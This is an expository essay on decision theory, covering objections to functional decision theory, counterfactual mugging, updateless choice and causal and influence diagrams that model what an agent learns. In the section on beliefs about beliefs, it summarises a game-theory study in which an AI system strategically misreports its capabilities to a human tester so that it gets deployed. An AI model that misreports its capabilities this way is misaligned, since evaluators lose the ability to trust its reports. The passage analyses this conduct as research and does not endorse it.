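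Schwarz adds that your credences may no longer obey the laws of probability after you suppose something mathematically false. He asks why FDT doesn't have you suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses" instead, which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. That supposition would be enough for every case in this section. Soares and Levinstein accept that a complete version of FDT needs a theory of impossible suppositions that nobody has yet supplied, although they think it is clear enough what depends on what in their own examples.

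### Ordinary blackmail

Schwarz also thinks that FDT gives bad advice where its calculations are clear. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would stop her. She is very good at predicting who will pay, and she seldom approaches anyone who won't. According to Schwarz, FDT tells you not to pay, because people who wouldn't pay are rarely blackmailed. He finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

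The numbers in this example matter more than Schwarz suggests. The blackmailer demands $1, and we can assume that ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and that she approaches everyone who would pay. FDT then favours refusing only if she approaches fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Above that error rate, FDT also tells you to pay. If she demanded $100,000, refusing would be the better policy at any error rate below one in ten. The objection is more serious in that version, because someone approached by mistake loses $1,000,000 by following a policy that was supposed to protect them.

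The dispute is partly about how to measure success. Those who pay do better among people who are being blackmailed, but those who would refuse do better among all the people the blackmailer might have targeted. Schwarz prefers to compare theories decision by decision, however each decision arose, though he concedes that he can't prove this is the right test. He also points out that you can get the advantages of refusing without FDT. A causal decision theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and blackmailers will learn to leave her alone.

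The most troubling of Schwarz's cases against FDT concerns having children. You know that children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not be here, so it advises you to have them. A causal decision theorist in your position stays childless and is happier. A defender of FDT can reply that a family that followed the advice to stay childless would probably have died out before producing anyone to benefit from it. That is true, but it's hard to see why you should make yourself miserable to secure an existence you already have.

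### Counterfactual mugging

In another case, called *counterfactual mugging*, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on tails. She explains all this after the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay on tails | gain $10,000 | lose $100 | $4,950 |
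| refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Updateless choice* means choosing the policy that looks best before any observation, and then following it whatever you observe. You pick the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w | π) × U(w, π),

where w ranges over possible worlds, U is utility, and the probabilities are your starting beliefs. You still use what you see, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. But you don't use it to change the probabilities with which you compare policies. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009, and Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a generalisation of it. An updateless agent pays the $100. Agents who follow CDT or EDT and are certain of tails refuse, because paying can no longer win them anything.

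Unlike the earlier cases, the mugging separates the question of whether to promise in advance to pay from the question of whether to pay once the coin has landed tails. Someone who takes only the large transparent box goes home with more money, whereas someone who pays on tails loses $100 and knows she will get nothing for it. Everyone agrees that you should promise in advance to pay if you can, and even a causal decision theorist would sign a contract before the toss. But here you made no promise. Someone who refuses can agree that she would have been $10,000 richer if the coin had landed heads and she were someone who pays on tails, and still deny that this is a reason to give away money now.

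People who favour paying answer that a good way of making decisions shouldn't require you to restrict your later choices in advance. Before the toss, you want your later self to pay on tails. You had already allowed for tails when you formed that preference, so it seems odd for the news of tails to reverse it. They compare the mugging to an ordinary bet, in which the loser pays although paying does her no good. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the loser of a bet agreed to its terms, and that agreement gives her a separate reason to pay.

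Raising the stakes makes it harder to ignore the result of the toss. Suppose a single toss settles fifty years of daily muggings. On tails, you would hand over $100 a day, or $1,825,000 in all, because of a result you have known since the first morning. The policy of paying still had a high expected value before the toss, since on heads you would have received $182,500,000. But that doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether you should still judge your acts by that policy once you know the result.

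If the predictor works by simulation, seeing tails may not be evidence that the coin landed tails. Suppose she simulates you only when the coin lands heads, and shows the simulated you a coin that has landed tails. When you see tails, you are then equally likely to be a real person who is about to lose $100 or a copy whose answer can win $10,000 for the real you. If you care about the real you, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under CDT, the same as before the toss. If the predictor doesn't simulate you, this argument doesn't apply, and the case for paying depends entirely on evaluating policies.

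One can also update and keep the policy's value intact. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a rule that removes the possibilities an observation rules out but carries their value forward as a fixed sum. Before it rescales the result, the rule replaces an agent's evaluation of a policy with

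value of the remaining possibilities + value of the excluded ones,

each weighted by its original probability. Applied to the mugging after tails, this gives −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. The agent accepts that the coin landed tails and pays anyway. This shows that an agent can represent the news accurately and still act on the earlier plan. It doesn't show that she should, since someone who refuses will ask why the $5,000 still counts.

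Aryal and colleagues built an agent along these lines and tested it on Newcomb's problem with boxes of $1 and $10. The agent followed the best policy, taking one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when she was right less often. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about the game.

### Where the starting beliefs come from

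The advice to decide as you would have before any observation is incomplete until you say which beliefs you had then. Isaacs and Levinstein describe one answer, *Cohesive Decision Theory*, on which you should follow the plan you would have committed to at birth, if you could have. But a newborn has no useful beliefs about coin tosses, so the theory has to supply them. An agent whose starting beliefs already include the result of the toss will refuse to pay. Someone who builds an updateless machine after seeing the coin land tails has no reason to build one that pays.

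The right choice is even less clear if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose she asks you for $100 because the digit is odd, and would have given you $10,000 if it had been even. The digit was never a matter of chance, and anyone with enough time could have calculated it. You refuse if your starting beliefs include everything you could have worked out. You may pay if they include only what you had worked out, but then thinking longer before you settle on a policy can change which policy is best.

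Unusual starting beliefs can also do lasting damage. Suppose you begin with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that you live in a world whose ruler gives $10,000,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugging in an ordinary world. In advance, refusing has an expected value of about $10,000, compared with $4,950 for paying. After collecting strong evidence that there is no such ruler, an ordinary agent stops taking him into account, but an updateless agent still gives him his original weight when she compares policies.

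Her defenders can say that other imaginary rulers would reward people for paying, and that the two kinds might cancel out. But nothing guarantees an exact balance, and with prizes this large, a small imbalance is enough to determine her choice. Defenders can also say that sensible starting beliefs would give such rulers almost no probability. Any agent who reasons with probabilities needs sensible starting beliefs, but an agent who updates can recover from bad ones by learning more.

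## What the cases share, and how a causal diagram can show knowledge

The letter and the transparent boxes are the last of eight cases in which a choice depends on what the agent has learned as well as on what is true. The table shows what a simple model left out of each case and how the choice changed.

| Case | What the agent learned | What the simple model left out | Changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
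| Monty Hall | the car isn't behind door 3 | how the host picks a door to open | switch, instead of seeing no reason to |
| Undetected deceiver | Sally is deceiving you | that you have found out | refuse the contract at $60, instead of buying it |
| Unmarked clock (three-world version) | which worlds you might be in | which evidence each world gives you | take the $1.10 bet only at b, instead of everywhere |
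| Reliable prophecy | you will be ill | that your choice helps to cause the illness | take the medicine, instead of refusing it |
| Smoking lesion | you want to smoke | that you have noticed the desire | smoke, for an evidential decision theorist |
| Imitator | which box it picked | that it didn't know where the prize was | pay $5 to look, instead of declining |
| Absent-minded driver | you are at an exit | that your plan affects how often you get there | keep to the plan, instead of adopting a worse one |
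| Letter and transparent boxes | a letter came, or the large box is full | that what you see depends on what you would do | refuse to pay, and leave the small box |

Philosophers still dispute the choices in the prophecy and in the last row.

Conditioning on a bare fact E can mislead an agent for three reasons. Learning E may give her evidence that E alone does not, as in the Monty Hall and clock cases. Learning E may prevent something that E makes likely, as in the case of Sally's letters. Finally, whether she learns E may depend on what she would do, as in the cases of the driver, the letter and the boxes.

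The other cases fit this list badly. The prophet warns exactly the people who will fall ill, so L(E) adds nothing to E. The difficulty in that case is that E depends on the agent's choice. In the smoking lesion, the agent already has the evidence she needs, but the model omits it. The imitator makes the opposite mistake by treating its pick as a sign that someone knew where the prize was, when nobody did.

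All eight fit better if we give what the agent learns its own place in a causal diagram:

world → what the agent learns → act → outcome

In the Monty Hall and clock cases, the simple model misdescribes the arrow into "what the agent learns". In the smoking lesion and imitator cases, it misdescribes the arrow out of that variable, because an act is evidence about the world only through whatever led the agent to choose it. Sally's contract needs an extra arrow directly from what the agent learns to the outcome. In the remaining cases, the agent's act or policy also affects what she learns, so the arrows may form a loop. Researchers have proposed several ways to draw the "what the agent learns" variable, and they differ in which of these problems they can handle.

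### Adding a report

The most direct method is to add a variable for whatever reached the agent. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes a manager who tests a sample of a product to find out whether a machine is properly aligned. If she isn't sure the result she received is the real one, she adds a report:

alignment → test result → report

She then conditions on the report, which requires her to say how likely that report would be given each possible test result. Shachter thinks this avoids "many famous paradoxes". If she is also unsure what the report says, she can add another variable for her reading of it, but eventually she has to treat something as certain.

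Leaving out an observation can be expensive. An accepted model of contract bidding, published in 1956, assumed that once a company knew its own bid, its rivals' bids gave no further information about what the contract was worth. According to Shachter, oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for Gulf Coast leases before analysts identified the mistake in 1971.

Suppose a lease is worth $100 million, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be $20 million too high or too low. The company with the highest estimate wins, with ties broken by lot. Each company's estimates are right on average, but with two bidders, the winning estimate is too high three times out of four, and $10 million too high on average. With five bidders, it is $18.75 million too high on average. A company that wins needs to condition on having won, which is a collider because it depends on both the company's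 own bid and its rivals' bids.

Shachter also draws the decision maker's whole background of beliefs and experience as a single dark node. This node represents an epistemic state, but it has only one possible value, and every probability is conditional on it. The diagram therefore can't show what the decision maker would have believed if things had gone differently.

### Influence diagrams

Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. An influence diagram has circles for uncertain variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows what that variable depends on. An arrow from a variable into a square, usually dashed, means that the agent knows that variable's value when she decides. Solving the diagram means finding the best policy.

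The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* gives an example in which checking for smoke costs 20, calling the fire department costs 200, and failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000. Suppose the chance of fire is 1% and there is smoke exactly when there is a fire. If the diagram has no arrow from smoke to the decision, the best you can do is never call, at an average cost of 50. If you check, you can call only when you see smoke, and the average cost falls to 22.

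Monty Hall is easy to draw, with ⇢ for a dashed arrow:

your first pick → door opened ← car

door opened ⇢ switch or stay → prize ← car

The diagram gives the right answer because the dashed arrow starts at the variable for which door the host opened. If it started at a variable for whether the car is behind door 3, you would get the wrong answer, 1/2. To draw an influence diagram, you have to specify what the agent observes, but you can still specify it incorrectly.

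The clock is harder to diagram, because a dashed arrow means that the agent knows a variable's exact value. If you add a variable for what she sees, with the value "9, 10 or 11" when the hand is at 10, solving the diagram amounts to conditioning on L(E), and she can tell that the hand is at 10. You can instead draw Isaacs and Russell's version, in which the hand's position produces a random guess and she knows only the guess. That diagram gives the plan they recommend, but it no longer contains evidence that she has and can't identify.

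The prophecy breaks a basic rule. *Influence Diagrams*, a textbook appendix, lists "No Loops" among the rules for drawing these diagrams, and the warning creates one:

illness → warning ⇢ medicine → illness

Shachter notes that you can often redraw variables that affect each other, for example by replacing a price and a quantity with a series of prices and quantities over time. This may not work for a system in which everything happens at once, if the system is inconsistent or indeterminate. The prophecy can be either. Suppose the medicine would cure someone, and she takes it only if warned. If the source warns her, she stays well and the warning is false. If it doesn't, she falls ill without a warning. The prophecy is then inconsistent, because no possible history has the source warning exactly the people who fall ill. If she instead takes the medicine only when not warned, the prophecy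 is indeterminate, because she could be warned and ill, or neither.

The transparent boxes raise a similar problem. The contents of the large box depend on what you would do if you saw it full, but the diagram has a square only for what you actually do. An arrow from that square to the prediction creates a loop, because you see the result of the prediction before you act.

The appendix also lists "No Forgetting". *Sequential Decisions* defines a no-forgetting agent as one who makes her decisions in a fixed order and remembers her earlier decisions and information. This definition excludes the absent-minded driver.

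### Graphs for missing data

Statisticians have to model what they failed to learn when people leave questions blank. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) adds two variables for every quantity that is sometimes missing. The first, R, is 0 when the value is revealed and 1 when it is concealed. The second is the recorded value, which equals the true value if R = 0 and is blank if R = 1. R = 0 therefore corresponds to L(E).

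Their example is a school survey with complete records of age and gender but gaps in the data on obesity:

obesity → recorded value ← R

If students lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow points into R. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer, an arrow points from age to R. If obese students are too embarrassed to answer, an arrow points from obesity to R.

Suppose half the students are younger, 10% of them are obese, and they all answer. The other half are older, 30% of them are obese, and only half of them answer. Among the students who answer, 16.7% are obese, although the true rate is 20%. Because only age affects who answers, you can find each age group's rate from the answers you have and average the two to get 20%.

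Mohan and Pearl prove that if obesity itself affects who answers, no method can recover the full distribution, however large the survey. Suppose that of 100 students, 10 answer "obese", 80 answer "not obese" and 10 don't answer. Two explanations fit these results equally well. Perhaps 20 students are obese and half of them were too embarrassed to answer, or perhaps about 11 are obese and every student had a one-in-ten chance of losing the questionnaire.

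A related variable sometimes helps fill in missing data. Suppose people's incomes affect whether they disclose them, but you know everyone's work experience. Among those who disclose their incomes, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners are experienced. If only income affects who discloses, the same rates hold among those who don't. So if 38% of the whole population are experienced, 30% must be high earners, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

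In Monty Hall, each door has its own R. The host never reveals a car, so what is behind a door affects whether he reveals it, and the graph shows that you can't ignore how he chooses. If you trust that the car is equally likely to be behind each door, you can estimate his habit, q, from past games in which the player picked door 1. He opens door 3 in (1 + q)/3 of them, so if he opened it in half of those games, q is 1/2.

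You could describe the clock with twelve yes-or-no variables, one for each position. When the hand is at 10, you learn that it is not at nine of the positions, and the values for 9, 10 and 11 are blank. But these graphs assume that you can see which values are blank, and those three are blank only when the hand is at 10, so the model again makes the evidence transparent.

Mohan and Pearl assume by default that R has no effect on the ordinary variables. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (2016) explains that R only indicates what is missing, and the process that generates the data shouldn't depend on R. This default is sensible for a survey, because reporting your weight doesn't change it. But agents gather information to act on it. The warning may affect whether you take the medicine and so whether you fall ill, and finding Sally's letters makes the contract worthless.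 You would have to drop the default to draw either case, and in the prophecy that would bring back the loop.

In the transparent boxes problem, the predictor's simulated copy of you may see a full box when the real box is empty. These graphs can't represent that false observation, because a recorded value in them is either correct or blank. You would need something like Shachter's report, which can be false.

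### Epistemic causal models

An agent's uncertainty can also be represented as the set of complete states it thinks possible, all governed by the same causal laws. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) defines an *epistemic causal model* as the set of these states together with the variables and the laws that fix each variable from its causes.

In their example, a sprinkler runs if someone pushes a button and the circuit is closed. Billie can see that nobody has pushed the button and that the sprinkler is off, but she can't see the circuit, which is closed.

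| State Billie thinks possible | Sprinkler now | Sprinkler if she pushes the button |
|---|---|---|
| circuit closed | off | on |
| circuit open | off | off |

To find out what Billie would know after pushing the button, you apply the intervention to both of her states. The sprinkler would in fact come on, but Billie doesn't know this, because it stays off in one of those states. Learning instead removes states. If she pushes the button and sees water, she removes the state with the open circuit and knows that the circuit is closed.

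This model neatly separates E from L(E). E is true if it holds in the actual state, and the agent knows E if it holds in every state in her set. The model also handles Thomason's puzzle about the undetected deceiver. "Sally is deceiving you and you don't know it" can be true, but if somebody announces it, you remove every state in which Sally is honest. You then know that she is deceiving you, so the sentence is no longer true.

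The model is too coarse for Monty Hall because it has no probabilities. With a coin-tossing host, doors 1 and 2 both remain possible whether you learn that the car isn't behind door 3 or that the host opened door 3. The set of states doesn't show that door 2 is twice as likely as door 1 after he opens it. The model gives a definite answer only if the host never opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, because then his opening it leaves only states with the car behind door 2.

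The clock doesn't fit at all, because Barbero and colleagues use a standard logic of knowledge, in which you know what you know and what you don't know. In this logic, if you think the hand could be at 9, 10 or 11, you would think the same at each of those positions. But when the hand is at 9, you should think it could be at 8, 9 or 10.

For the prophecy, the model shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. The warning leaves three states:

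- You are untreatable and take the medicine.
- You are untreatable and refuse it.
- You are treatable and refuse it.

In Gallow's order, you apply the intervention "take the medicine" to these three states, and you stay well in the last one. In Hitchcock's order, you intervene first and then learn that you are ill, which leaves only untreatable states. The language of Barbero and colleagues can express both orders, but it doesn't settle which one to use when deciding.

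Their model can represent the transparent boxes only if you add variables for what you would do and for whether you are the simulated copy. Even then, what you learn has to be "I see a full box", because in this model you can only learn things that are true.

Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their model can't doubt the causal laws, because every state she thinks possible has to obey them. Billie, for example, can't wonder whether the button controls the sprinkler. You can get around this by turning the doubtful law into a doubtful fact, such as whether a wire connects the two, but then you have to anticipate each possible doubt. They also note that their rule for interventions assumes the agent knows the intervention is happening. That makes sense when Billie imagines pushing the button herself, but less so when someone else imagines it being pushed without her knowledge.

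Knowing all the events and laws isn't always enough to know what caused something. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) describes a driverless car that makes a turn, is hacked, and then makes another turn. Turning damages a hacked car. If you know the car was sound at the start, you know that the hack and the second turn caused the damage. But if someone might have hacked it before the trip, the first turn might have caused the damage.

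### Mechanised causal graphs

The loops in the prophecy and the transparent boxes come from treating what an agent would do as if it were what she does. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two. In a *mechanised causal graph*, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. With the less important mechanisms left out, the transparent boxes look like this:

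policy → rule for predicting → prediction ⇢ act

policy → act → payoff ← prediction

The prediction depends on the policy, and the act depends on both the policy and what the agent sees, so the diagram has no loop. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making predictions depend on policies in general, because a prediction of the act itself can contradict the story. For example, someone who takes only the large box when it is empty, and both boxes when it is full, would make every such prediction wrong.

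The graph also makes the difference between decision theories exact. With U for utility, they maximise these expected values:

- EDT: E[U | act, observation]
- CDT: E[U | do(act), observation]
- Updateless choice: E[U | do(policy)]

Updateless choice changes two things, since it intervenes on the policy and also stops conditioning on the observation. In an updateless version of EDT, you condition on the policy instead of intervening on it. In the graph for FDT, arrows can also stand for subjunctive dependence. MacDermott and colleagues combine these options into six theories and apply them to Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy:

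| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The middle column depends only on whether the agent updates, and has nothing to do with what counts as a cause.

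In Monty Hall, the host's protocol determines which door he opens, and you can be unsure about that protocol and learn about it. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the host opens door 3, the probability that q is 1 rises to 2/3, because a host with q = 1 opens door 3 twice as often as a host with q = 0. Your door then wins with probability 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as against a host who tosses a coin. In the clock case, you can draw Isaacs and Russell's model directly, with arrows into your credence from both your plan and your guess, and look for the best plan. The graph adds nothing for someone who insists that evidence is opaque even without a guess.

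The prophecy needs a small change to avoid the loop. Let the source warn you exactly when you *would* fall ill after hearing a warning. With the same 1,000 people and costs as before, the four policies have these average results:

| If warned | If not warned | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| take the medicine | take the medicine | −2 |
| refuse | refuse | −5 |
| take the medicine | refuse | −5.1 |
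| refuse | take the medicine | −5.5 |

An updateless agent therefore takes the medicine whether or not she is warned. Under that policy, only untreatable people hear a warning, so the medicine never helps anyone who hears one. The policy is still worth following because treatable people who would take the medicine after a warning don't get one, and they take the medicine anyway and stay well. Someone who has just been warned can object, as in the counterfactual mugging, that the policy does her no good now.

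### Does a world model need a special kind of variable?

Mechanised graphs include separate variables for policies, and influence diagrams mark decisions with a distinct shape. Demski thinks decisions need no special shape or name. In a discussion of his essay on CDT, EDT and updateless choice, he described an influence diagram as an ordinary probabilistic network in which the probabilities at the decision must satisfy some standard of good choice.

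A commenter called Vaniver defended the shapes. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows alone don't show that you should set your own act and not the predictor's prediction. You have to read the labels to see this, whereas a square shows it at once. Demski replied that special shapes encourage people to think of agents as standing outside the world and acting on it. He would rather recognise agents from the diagram's structure than declare them from the start.

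Vaniver then shifted the argument from decisions to models. A thermostat reacts without imagining anything, but a person considers various acts and picks one. Vaniver's own model of the world contains both kinds of thing, and he thought it made sense to distinguish them, since a model inside the world usually depends on the ordinary things around it. Demski didn't see the need, because every variable in a world model is already part of somebody's imagination. But he wanted a kind of diagram that could better show how an agent's model is used in her decisions.

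Demski and Vaniver each seem right about a different question. A weather forecaster's credence in rain depends on the barometer and affects whether she carries an umbrella, so an ordinary variable can represent it, as Demski says. But no arrow shows that the credence is *about* rain, and unless you know what it is about, you can't ask whether the forecaster is mistaken. Sjölander's variable for the agent's subjective model in the smoking lesion has the same gap unless you specify what each value represents. This supports Vaniver's distinction, though you could record it in the values of a variable without inventing a new type.

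### Beliefs about beliefs

The gap matters more when agents model each other. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents who disagree about what game they are playing. The framework uses a collection of *subjective* models, one of which is marked as correct. Each model contains a diagram of the game and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the collection.

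In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the system thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human can see the system's true capability and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying it. The system wrongly thinks the human sees only its report and wants to deploy it only if its capability is low.

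Two subjective models are enough to describe this situation, including each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs, at every level. In the correct model, the human is certain of the correct model and the system is certain of the mistaken one. In the mistaken model, both are certain of the mistaken one. Most earlier work assumes that all agents start from shared probabilities and then learn different things. That is impossible here because the system gives the correct model probability zero in both models. The shared probabilities would have to do the same, and the human could not then have become certain of the correct model.

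Foxabbott and colleagues find the usual idea of equilibrium too weak for such games. It requires each agent to respond well to the others' policies, but lets the system expect the human to act at random in the game the system believes in. They instead cut off the beliefs at some depth and work upwards. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects honest reports. It concludes that the human will deploy it whenever it reports low capability, so it always reports low. The human foresees this and deploys the system only when its capability is in fact low, so the system averages a payoff of 0.8 instead of the 1 it expected.

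This approach has two limits as a general account of knowledge. Its agents always know their own beliefs, which again excludes the clock. Foxabbott and colleagues also point out that, although each subjective model contains a diagram, the whole structure has no graph of its own. It can therefore represent models within models, but not in the single diagram Demski wanted.

### Probabilities that nobody has

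Every device described here requires more probabilities than a model of the facts alone. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so a full model needs 1,023 probabilities. If the model also covers which facts you learn, each combination has 1,024 possible patterns of learning, and the model needs more than a million probabilities.

A diagram reduces this number by leaving out arrows. If your chance of learning each fact depends only on that fact, 20 extra probabilities are enough. But somebody has to justify leaving out the other arrows, and the data may not help. When at least two variables are incomplete, a test by Mohan and Pearl can refute the assumption that the gaps depend only on fully recorded variables, but it can't confirm it. In the school survey, for example, embarrassment and bad luck can produce identical answers.

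Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the effects of an act by randomly assigning acts to people in the agent's situation, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. To estimate the effects of a policy, you would assign policies instead. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a program gave a different output everywhere it runs, including inside other people's predictions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find that out.
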